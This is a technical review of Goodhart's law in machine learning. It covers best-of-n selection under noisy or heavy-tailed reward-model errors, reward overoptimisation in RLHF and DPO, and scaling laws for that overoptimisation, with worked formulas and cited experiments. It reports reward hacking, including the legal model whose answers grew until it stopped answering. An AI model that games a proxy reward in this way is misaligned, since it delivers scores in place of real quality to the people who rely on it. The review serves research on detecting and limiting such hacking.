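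Shrinking every weight can favour behaviours that are easier to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with two behaviours, one more predictive and the other much harder to manipulate. As they increased the lasso penalty, the rule first dropped the behaviour that was harder to manipulate, because it was the weaker predictor in unmanipulated data. The robust method moved weight towards that behaviour. In Kenya, the robust rule for income cut the weight on calls by 13 per cent and the weight on texts sent by 73 per cent, whereas a uniform reduction would have cut both by the same percentage.

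Regulators often take the simpler course of leaving out items that people can manipulate. *Strategic Feature Selection*, a study motivated by American payments to health insurers, examines when this makes predictions more accurate. It may not help, because an item that people can manipulate may still contain useful information. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated the same approach with the Kenyan data, excluding the behaviours that were easiest to manipulate made the rules harder to manipulate but sometimes less accurate. In extreme cases, no remaining behaviour was predictive enough to use.

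Repeated re-estimation did no better in their simulations. Accuracy approached that of the robust rule after about four rounds and then deteriorated. For intelligence, accuracy eventually fell below its level before any retraining. In another simulation, with invented data, the rule kept switching between a high and a low weight on the most easily manipulated behaviour. Each new version looked accurate on the latest data until people responded to it. A lender therefore cannot count on the smooth approach to 0.68 in the worked example.

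All of these arguments for restraint depend on somebody responding to the weight. If m is zero in Frankel and Kartik's model, x stays the same whatever the weight, so the best weight is 1 and anything lower only adds misallocation. Their model therefore gives no reason to lower the weight when a computer searches a fixed list of options that can't react to being scored. It applies to training a machine-learning model only if that model responds to its score as an applicant does.

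## Choosing the best of n candidates by a noisy score

Machine-learning researchers often have a language model write n answers to a question, score each answer, and keep the one with the highest score. They call this best-of-n selection. The answers already exist when the scoring starts, so they can't change in response to it, as loan applicants' behaviour can, and any failure has to come from errors in the scores. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the weakest possible selection is at n = 2.

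### Normal errors

Suppose a candidate's score is its goal value plus an independent error, and the goal value and error are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. As in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case, candidates that score s then have an average goal value of s/2.

The highest of n standard normal draws averages 0.56 for n = 2 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Scores have a variance of 2, so the winner's expected score is √2 times these averages. Its expected goal value is half its expected score.

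| n | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected goal value | Correlation of score and goal among winners | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.48 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.33 | 5.91 |

The correlations are across the winners of many hypothetical repetitions of the same selection. The KL divergence of the winner's distribution from that of a single random candidate is ln n − (n − 1)/n when no two scores tie.

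Even with only two candidates, the chosen candidate's score overstates its value on the goal, but that value keeps rising as more candidates are added. The gains diminish, with the first 16 candidates adding 1.25 and the next 984 adding only 1.04.

The correlation between score and goal falls from 0.71 to 0.64 even at n = 2, and is about 0.38 among candidates with scores in the top tenth. An extra point of score still goes with an extra half point of goal. The correlation is lower because the selected candidates have more similar scores, while the part of the goal that the score can't predict varies as much as before. The any-use claim is therefore true here, and the strong-optimisation claim is false, since no amount of selection makes the goal worse.

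### Why heavy tails matter

An extreme score can come from an excellent candidate, a huge error, or some of each. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error near 4 is about 3 per cent as likely as one near 3, and an error near 7 is only 0.15 per cent as likely as one near 6. A very high score is then hard to explain by error alone, so the candidate is probably good.

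Now suppose the likelihood of an error falls with the fourth power of its size. An error near 101 is 96 per cent as likely as one near 100. A poor candidate needs a slightly larger error than a good one to reach the same score, but the larger error is almost as common. An extreme score is therefore almost no evidence of quality, and the winner's score is mostly error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a heavy tail as one in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

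In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive what happens as n grows without limit, for goals with a finite maximum and errors independent of the goal. The winner's expected goal value approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they have exponential tails, and returns to that of a randomly picked candidate if they have heavy tails, such as power laws. For example, if half of all answers are correct, a correct answer is worth one point more than a wrong one, and the errors follow a Laplace distribution (exponential on both sides) with a scale of 1, the winner is correct at most 73 per cent of the time.

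A small change to the normal example shows how this happens. Suppose that one score in 1,000 also receives an error, regardless of the candidate's quality, and that this error follows a power law and is never below 1,000. If any candidates have this error, one of them wins, and its expected goal value is almost exactly zero. The winner's expected goal value is therefore the earlier figure multiplied by 0.999ⁿ, the probability that no candidate has this error.

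| n | Chance of at least one huge error | Expected goal value, normal errors only | Expected goal value, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The goal's value peaks at about 1.6 with between 100 and 200 candidates. Someone who tested the scorer only up to n = 16 would hardly notice the difference, but at n = 10,000 the selection achieves nothing.

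### Weak and strong Goodhart

The last two rows of the table illustrate El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong law, under which further selection harms the goal. Under their weak law, further selection is useless but harmless. The weak law holds when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Past a certain threshold, score and goal are uncorrelated among the remaining candidates, and raising the threshold further doesn't change the expected goal value.

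When the error follows a power law, the goal in the model first rises as selection gets stronger, then falls back to the average it would have without selection. While it falls, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. The worst candidates that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores.

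El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from this. If ρ is the correlation between score and goal among all candidates, it can be counter-productive to select a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). For a correlation of 0.9 that means keeping at least the top 49 per cent, and for 0.99 the top 14 per cent. By this rule, picking the best of ten is risky even when the correlation is 0.99. But the rule assumes power-law errors. In the normal example the correlation is 0.71, so the rule would forbid any selection, although picking the best of 1,000 works well.

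In the strong law, "harm" means that the goal falls from its peak. If errors are independent of the goal, best-of-n can't do worse on average than picking a candidate at random, for any error tails and any n. Making a candidate better raises its score by the same amount without changing its error, so it can only improve the candidate's chance of winning. The goal can end up below its starting point only if the errors depend on the goal.

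### Errors that depend on the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error's distribution depends on the goal, stricter selection can make the expected goal value fall without limit. In their example, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates.

Dependence doesn't always do damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a goal G and an error ξ that are jointly normal and may be correlated. When the score exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal value is approximately

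m × (Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var ξ + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance of G and ξ. If G has a variance of 1 and ξ a variance of 0.25, the multiplier is 0.80 without covariance, 0.71 with a covariance of 0.25, and 1.00 with a covariance of −0.25. Negative covariance helps because a good candidate must overcome its own unfavourable error to reach the threshold.

Their result requires the goal to vary more than the error, which guarantees a positive numerator. Without that condition, choosing the better-scoring of two candidates can lower the goal on average, even when the errors are normally distributed. For example, if Var ξ is 4 and Cov is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25. Such a score is negatively correlated with the goal before any selection, so nobody should have used it as a proxy.

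When the condition holds, the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates falls towards zero, but the goal keeps rising without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* Goodhart, and the first table shows an example. They define the strong law more strictly, requiring the goal to approach its minimum, so the power-law case in which the goal returns to its average counts as weak.

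In a strong case of Goodhart failure, the goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error is heavy-tailed overall but tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. If the overall chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², a threshold ten times the smallest possible error cuts the expected goal value from 1 to about 0.01. If the chance falls as 1/x³, the same threshold cuts it to about 0.001. The lighter tail lowers the expected goal value more because a huge error is then stronger evidence of a poor candidate.

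### What the limits imply for small n

These theorems all describe what happens as selection becomes unlimited. Ranking candidates by score percentile u, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), helps apply them to a small n. The winner falls below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ. The result of best-of-n therefore depends mainly on the quality of the candidates with roughly the top 1/n of scores.

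Gui and colleagues bound how much a fault in the scorer can affect the result. Suppose the goal is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the scorer has an unknown fault that affects only the top 0.1 per cent of scores. The fault can change the winner's chance of being correct by at most 1.6 percentage points at n = 16, but by as much as 63 points at n = 1,000. In their simulations with heavy-tailed errors, the goal started falling before n = 512 when the tails were very heavy. With a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal over most of its range, the goal was still rising at n = 512, although it provably falls eventually.

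A heavy tail therefore doesn't make light selection dangerous, but good results at small n don't show that large n is safe. Maier, Maier and David (2025) stress the second point in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the strong law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because developers can't show that the gap between what they intend and what they train meets the conditions for a milder outcome. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that AI optimisation needs a principled limit. The limit theorems support caution about indefinite optimisation, but they give no reason to expect failure at any particular n. For best-of-n, a developer who can check a sample of answers can estimate the breaking point. This isn't possible when nobody can measure the goal, which is the case that most concerns Maier and colleagues.

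Results for finite n also exist, but they often describe worst cases. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-n falls short of the best alternative by at least a constant times √n times the reward model's error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of scores that excludes power laws, the winner's expected score grows no faster than a power of log n, though this does not limit how bad the winner can be.

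### The errors of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score answers. The first, Starling 7B, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The second, a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B, gave approximately normal scores to 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

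Kwa and colleagues then searched directly for strings that Starling would overrate. Using the best one found for 1 per cent of outputs would have moved the chat model about 13 nats from where it started and raised its average score by less than 0.03. This is fairly good evidence that enormous Starling scores are not easy to reach. But the test measured scores, not errors, and they think real errors probably do depend on the goal.

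Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score a dataset with 10,000 answers to each problem in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The higher average helps correct answers get selected when there are few candidates, but when there are many, wrong answers are selected because their greater spread produces the highest scores.

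If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, a gap of 1.5 between the means gives an n* of about 90, and a gap of 2 gives about 3,000. Small differences in the quality of a reward model can therefore move the turning point a long way. Past it, accuracy falls towards zero even though both distributions have light tails. In about 11 per cent of the cases Yano and colleagues examined, wrong answers had the higher average score, and under normal scores even choosing between two answers would do harm.

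Gui and colleagues found harm at small n in whole sets of questions. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others were at their best with no selection:

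| Reward model, on the coding task | Accuracy lost by n = 32, compared with a random answer |
|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 7.6 points |

These three cases meet the strict definition of harm, and the harm begins with the lightest possible selection. Starling is one of them, although its scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Across the 65 combinations, the spread of the highest scores poorly predicted which reward models would fail. Failure depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are correct, and checking that requires labelled answers.

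The format of a reward model's input can also matter. On a set of mathematics problems, Gui and colleagues found that the best n for one reward model fell from 64 to 4 when they gave it the answer without the question. The same failure did not occur when they replaced the question with a placeholder, so the change in format may have done more damage than the missing information.

### Choosing n, or softening the choice

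If a developer can check some answers, choosing n is a calculation. Let Q(u) be the average goal value of candidates at score percentile u. The winner's expected goal value is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to u = 1.

On the invented curve Q(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰, quality rises with the score up to about the 89th percentile and then falls. The expected quality of the top-scoring candidate among n is n/(n + 1) − n/(2(n + 20)). This is 0.48 for n = 1 and 0.62 for n = 2, peaks at 0.75 for n = 8, where the developer should stop, and falls to 0.60 by n = 64.

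Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues call this stopping point the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates it from a sample of scores and true values. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't have more turning points than Q(u). So if quality rises and then falls as the score increases, it is safe to stop at the first n where another candidate no longer helps.

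Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e raised to λ times its score. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. They tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, reversing the relationship between score and quality for the top-scoring answers. When the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, the tuned soft rule achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one. Where a small model's scores conflicted with the larger one's throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

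Capping n and softening the choice seem to work about equally well. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to decide whether to cap n and the other half to test the result. In the six coding combinations with unreliable top scores, both methods improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with using n = 32. Across all 65 combinations, the gains were below 1 point, because neither method was necessary for most reward models.

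Yano and colleagues' method needs no labels. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for a problem, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated n*. This improved accuracy and saved computation on problems where ordinary best-of-n deteriorated. But the method can't detect problems where the reward model scores wrong answers higher than correct ones on average.

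The results for robots are more mixed. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, had a simulated robot choose among up to 75 possible movements, using a scorer to which they had added known errors. Averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for an accurate scorer. Success fell on some tasks, such as handing over a can of soda, where it dropped from 50 per cent at n = 5 to 10 per cent at n = 75. Each of those two figures comes from only ten attempts, and Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed the effect.

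A softer choice at n = 75 raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent when the scorer underestimated how strongly the robot arm would respond. It helped much less when the scorer estimated object positions wrongly, and no single setting was best for every kind of error. Khattar and colleagues also tried rejecting every movement that the scorer predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe movements that passed this filter and were chosen still rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75, because larger sets of candidates contained more high-scoring movements that the scorer wrongly predicted to be safe.

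## Language models trained against a learned reward

Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged. Developers can also train the model to write answers that a reward model scores highly, and each round of training then changes the answers scored in the next. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the failure much as the strong-optimisation claim does, saying that high scores accompany real quality early in training. That early match depends on how the score and the goal are related before training begins.

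### How the training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. The result is the base policy.
2. The base policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people choose. In the usual formula, an answer that scores one point more than its rival wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent.
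4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This step repeats many times.

In the fourth step developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. If the penalty is 1/λ for each nat of KL divergence, the best possible policy gives output x the probability

p(x) = q(x) · exp(λR(x)) / Z,

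where q(x) is its probability under the base policy, R(x) is its proxy score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Soft best-of-n weights its candidates in the same way, and here too λ measures pressure, in units that depend on the scale of the scores. Real training only approximates this reweighting, but the formula is simple enough to show when mild pressure helps.

### The covariance condition

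Let G(x) be the goal value of output x. Its average under the reweighted policy is

E[G] = Σ q(x) G(x) exp(λR(x)) / Σ q(x) exp(λR(x)).

Differentiating with respect to λ multiplies each term of both sums by R(x), and the quotient rule then gives

dE[G]/dλ = E[GR] − E[G] · E[R] = Cov(G, R),

where all the averages are over the current policy's outputs. At λ = 0 the current policy is the base policy. The first small amount of pressure therefore raises the goal if goal and proxy have a positive covariance among the base policy's outputs, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. The same formula holds at every later λ, with the covariance that the policy has by then. The goal stops rising when that covariance reaches zero.

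Replacing G with R gives the rate at which the average proxy score rises, which is the proxy's variance. Gui and colleagues use this identity for the case where proxy and goal are the same. Because a variance is never negative, the average score never falls, even if the goal does, so a developer can't learn the sign of the covariance between proxy and goal by watching the score.

Training reweights answers separately for each prompt, so the relevant covariance is among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose a reward model gives every answer to an easy question the same high score and every answer to a hard question the same low score. Its scores correlate with accuracy across the dataset, but training on them has no effect because the scores don't differ between answers to the same question.

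For small λ, the KL divergence is approximately λ² times half the variance of R. Substituting this into the derivative gives

change in the goal ≈ ρ · σ · √(2 KL),

where ρ is the correlation between goal and proxy under the base policy and σ is the standard deviation of the goal. With a correlation of 0.5, the first 0.02 nats raise the goal by 0.1 standard deviations, and it takes 0.08 nats to raise it by 0.2. With a correlation of −0.5 the losses follow the same pattern. Because of the square root, the goal changes fastest per nat at the very start, so a small divergence budget gives less protection against a bad proxy than its size suggests.

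Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which performance on the goal can only rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise to a single peak and then fall as optimisation pressure grows.

### Three possible answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, constructs a small example in which training on a useful proxy ends in harm. A model can give three answers to a prompt:

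| Answer | Base probability | Goal value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is a mixture of 60 per cent goal and 40 per cent irrelevant feature, and C has much more of that feature than the others. C is the worst answer but has the highest score, by a small margin. Among the base policy's outputs the covariance of goal and proxy is still positive, at 0.0097, and the correlation is 0.88. Gans compares the base policy's average goal value with the limit under unlimited pressure, which is 0.4. The reweighting formula supplies the values in between:

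| λ | KL (nats) | Probability of C | Average proxy | Average goal | Correlation of goal and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 | −0.06 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 | −1.00 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 | −1.00 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from B to A, because the gap between their scores is seven times the gap between A and C. By λ = 30 the policy hardly ever gives answer B, and further training can raise the score only by moving probability from A to C. The goal peaks near λ = 29 and falls below its starting level at about λ = 121, when the policy is 1.1 nats from the base policy. Between λ = 30 and λ = 200 the average proxy rises by only 0.015, while the goal falls by 0.31.

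Both claims about Goodhart's law hold here. The correlation drops from 0.88 to 0.70 while the goal is still improving, as the any-use claim requires, and harm occurs only under strong optimisation pressure. One rare bad answer that scores slightly higher than the good one is enough to produce this result, without heavy-tailed errors.

Some definitions of reward hacking cover only cases like this one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that applies only to proxies correlated with the goal under the base policy. Such a proxy counts as hackable if maximising it leaves the goal below the base policy's level. This definition rules out harm from the first small step under exact reweighting, at least when the correlation holds within each prompt.

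### Gao's experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI published the best-known measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Comparing proxy and goal at many levels of pressure would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of humans. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

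The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and the base policy's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted well:

- **Best-of-n:** gold score = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then found that it also predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

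Their formulas also show how much a developer gives up by stopping early. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At half that distance, d = α/(4β), the gain is

(α/4β) × (α − α/4) = 3α²/(16β),

which is 75 per cent of the peak. The same calculation for reinforcement learning gives 85 per cent. These shares are the same for every α and β, provided both are positive:

| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
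|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
| ½ | ¼ | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

If best-of-n peaked at 4 nats (n = 147), a developer could stop at 1 nat (n = 6) and keep three-quarters of the gain. Overshooting the peak by the same factor, to 16 nats, would lose the whole gain.

The formulas are less informative about very light pressure. In the best-of-n formula, a positive α guarantees an initial benefit. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably doesn't hold there. The set-up also favoured early success. The proxies learned from the gold model's choices between answers that the language model had written. A reward model that predicts such choices better than chance will normally have a positive covariance with the judge's own scores for those answers. If human judges mistook confident answers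 for correct ones, the reward model would learn the same error, and its covariance with real quality could be negative even if it predicted their choices perfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this gap between what people judge and what they intend. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score declined more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. The 6-billion-parameter language model started from a higher level than the smaller one and so benefited less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

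Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so an amount that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Penalising KL had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that the form of the penalty can matter. The usual penalty measures divergence from the original base policy throughout training. In the paper's experiments, periodically resetting the reference to the current policy worked better than using a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule, although in theory the schedule would lead to the same final policy. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the policy close to a region where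 the reward model has already proved reliable. If so, two policies at the same distance from the base policy can differ in quality because training reached them by different routes.

### How much divergence the data supports

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but no simple rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They assume that the goal values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of K nats, then no method of using the data can raise the goal by more than

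σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of those are relevant to the prompt, the data covers only about 2pM relevant answers, and a policy can at best find the best of them. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and moving from an even spread over N answers to a single one takes ln N nats of divergence. With N = 2pM, the data can't guide divergence beyond about ln(2pM) nats.

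If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons support at most 2.6 nats of divergence, and 300,000 support at most 8.7. The largest possible gain rises from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. Five hundred times as much data supports only about three times as much divergence and less than twice the gain. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so developers can't use the formula to calculate a safe budget from scratch. It is more useful to a developer who has already found a good budget and then collects more data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats, or about 1.2 by the more cautious of the paper's two bounds.

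Exceeding this budget does no harm in the theory itself. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can come close to the limit by using a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the goal given the comparisons. With such a proxy, the expected goal always equals the expected score, so it levels off under too much divergence instead of falling. It falls only if the reward model estimates the goal less accurately from the same data, as real ones presumably do. The formula therefore shows where more pressure stops helping, but not how much damage it does afterwards.

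To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks and a curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the choices.

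These fits describe the height of the peak, so they support the idea that returns to data diminish very quickly, but they test less directly whether the best divergence grows as the formula predicts. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They chose or reweighted answers that the language model had already written, without training it with reinforcement learning, and they list testing actual training as future work.

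### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no questions from a legal benchmark, and its accuracy fell almost as soon as training began. They used a handwritten formula as the proxy instead of a learned reward model. The formula rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct. For each question the model wrote eight answers, and training made those with above-average scores more likely.

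Sahoo and Shenk tested three early versions of the model on 84 questions that they had kept out of training:

| Training step, of 476 | KL divergence | Proxy score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, from 42 correct answers out of 84 to 28, at a divergence below 0.01 nats. The drop is a little over two standard errors, so chance may account for part of it. Sahoo and Shenk ran the training only once.

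If the reported divergence refers to whole answers, it is hard to reconcile with such a large fall. By Pinsker's inequality, two policies that are KL nats apart can differ by at most √(KL/2) in the probability of any event, which is 6 percentage points for 0.00725 nats. Even if the versions at steps 15 and 45 had moved in opposite directions from the base policy, their true accuracies on similar questions could differ by only about 8 points. However, training programs of this type usually log the average divergence per token (a word or part of a word). If these figures are per-token averages, then at step 45 the model had moved about 1 nat over an answer of 136 tokens, the typical length near the start of the run. The damage would still have occurred within the first tenth of training, but the optimisation pressure would be comparable to best-of-6 rather than close to zero.

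Gao and colleagues warn that a very small but well-targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Pinsker's inequality limits this effect on average accuracy, which can't change by more than 7 percentage points under a budget of 0.01 nats for whole answers. But the same budget places almost no limit on how much more common a rare behaviour can become. An answer that the base policy gives once in a million times can become one in a thousand with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats, so a small budget doesn't make training safe if such answers are dangerous enough.

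Accuracy had clearly collapsed by the end of training, falling from 0.500 to 0.072 on a larger set of 320 questions. The share of responses that contained a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 per cent, which accounts for the whole decline. When the model did answer, it was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent before training, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk had asked the model to put its yes or no at the end and had limited each response to 256 tokens. The proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so responses grew until there was no room left for an answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid giving a definite answer, and suggest testing it again with a higher limit.

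### Decline within one pass over the data

Some methods train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reverses the reweighting formula. If p is the best policy for some reward R, then R(x) must equal ln(p(x)/q(x))/λ plus a constant. DPO adjusts the policy so that this implied reward is higher for the answers people preferred than for those they rejected.

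Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalties on divergence, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. Models with a weak penalty did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse before finishing one pass through it. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none with IPO.

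A quarter of a pass through the data is early in training, but the optimisation pressure by then is not necessarily light. Under the same penalties, the smallest model moved much further from its base policy than the larger ones. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted quality against √KL, the formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted well. A quadratic curve in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these results don't show which formula is better. The models also improved before they declined, which suggests that the comparisons were a useful guide at first.

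The decline needs a different explanation from the one for RLHF, because the model is never trained on a reward model's scores for new answers, which might be too high. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to answers that nobody compared. Suppose one person prefers answer 1 to answer 2, another prefers answer 2 to answer 1, and answer 3 doesn't appear in the data. DPO gives its best possible training score both to a policy that chooses equally between answers 1 and 2 and to one that always chooses answer 3. Real preference data covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many policies fit it equally well, and some of them put most of their probability on answers that no person has judged. In a small artificial problem, all three methods shifted substantial probability to such answers.

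### Was the covariance negative from the start?

In Gao's experiment the gold score rose before it fell, so the covariance was positive at the start and became negative during training. The same is probably true of most of Rafailov's runs, although the covariance condition fits them less exactly because DPO's implicit reward changes with the policy.

The legal proxy was probably no help even at the start. Before training, a related score that depended almost entirely on length was slightly negatively correlated with correctness. That correlation isn't quite the relevant covariance, which is among answers to the same question, because it mixed answers to different questions. But the model already failed to give a properly formatted answer 10 per cent of the time. If those failures were mostly long responses that ran into the limit, longer answers to the same question were less likely to be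 correct even before training. The relationship then got worse as the average response approached 256 tokens.

Learned reward models can also start with a negative covariance between the score and the goal. Three of those that Gui and colleagues tested on coding problems gave their best results with no selection. The gain from keeping the higher-scoring of two answers (best-of-2) is exactly twice the covariance between the goal and the score's percentile. A developer can therefore test the starting relationship easily by labelling pairs of answers from the base policy and checking whether the higher-scoring one is better on average. Percentiles and raw scores can occasionally give covariances with different signs, but a reward model that fails this test is a poor candidate for training.

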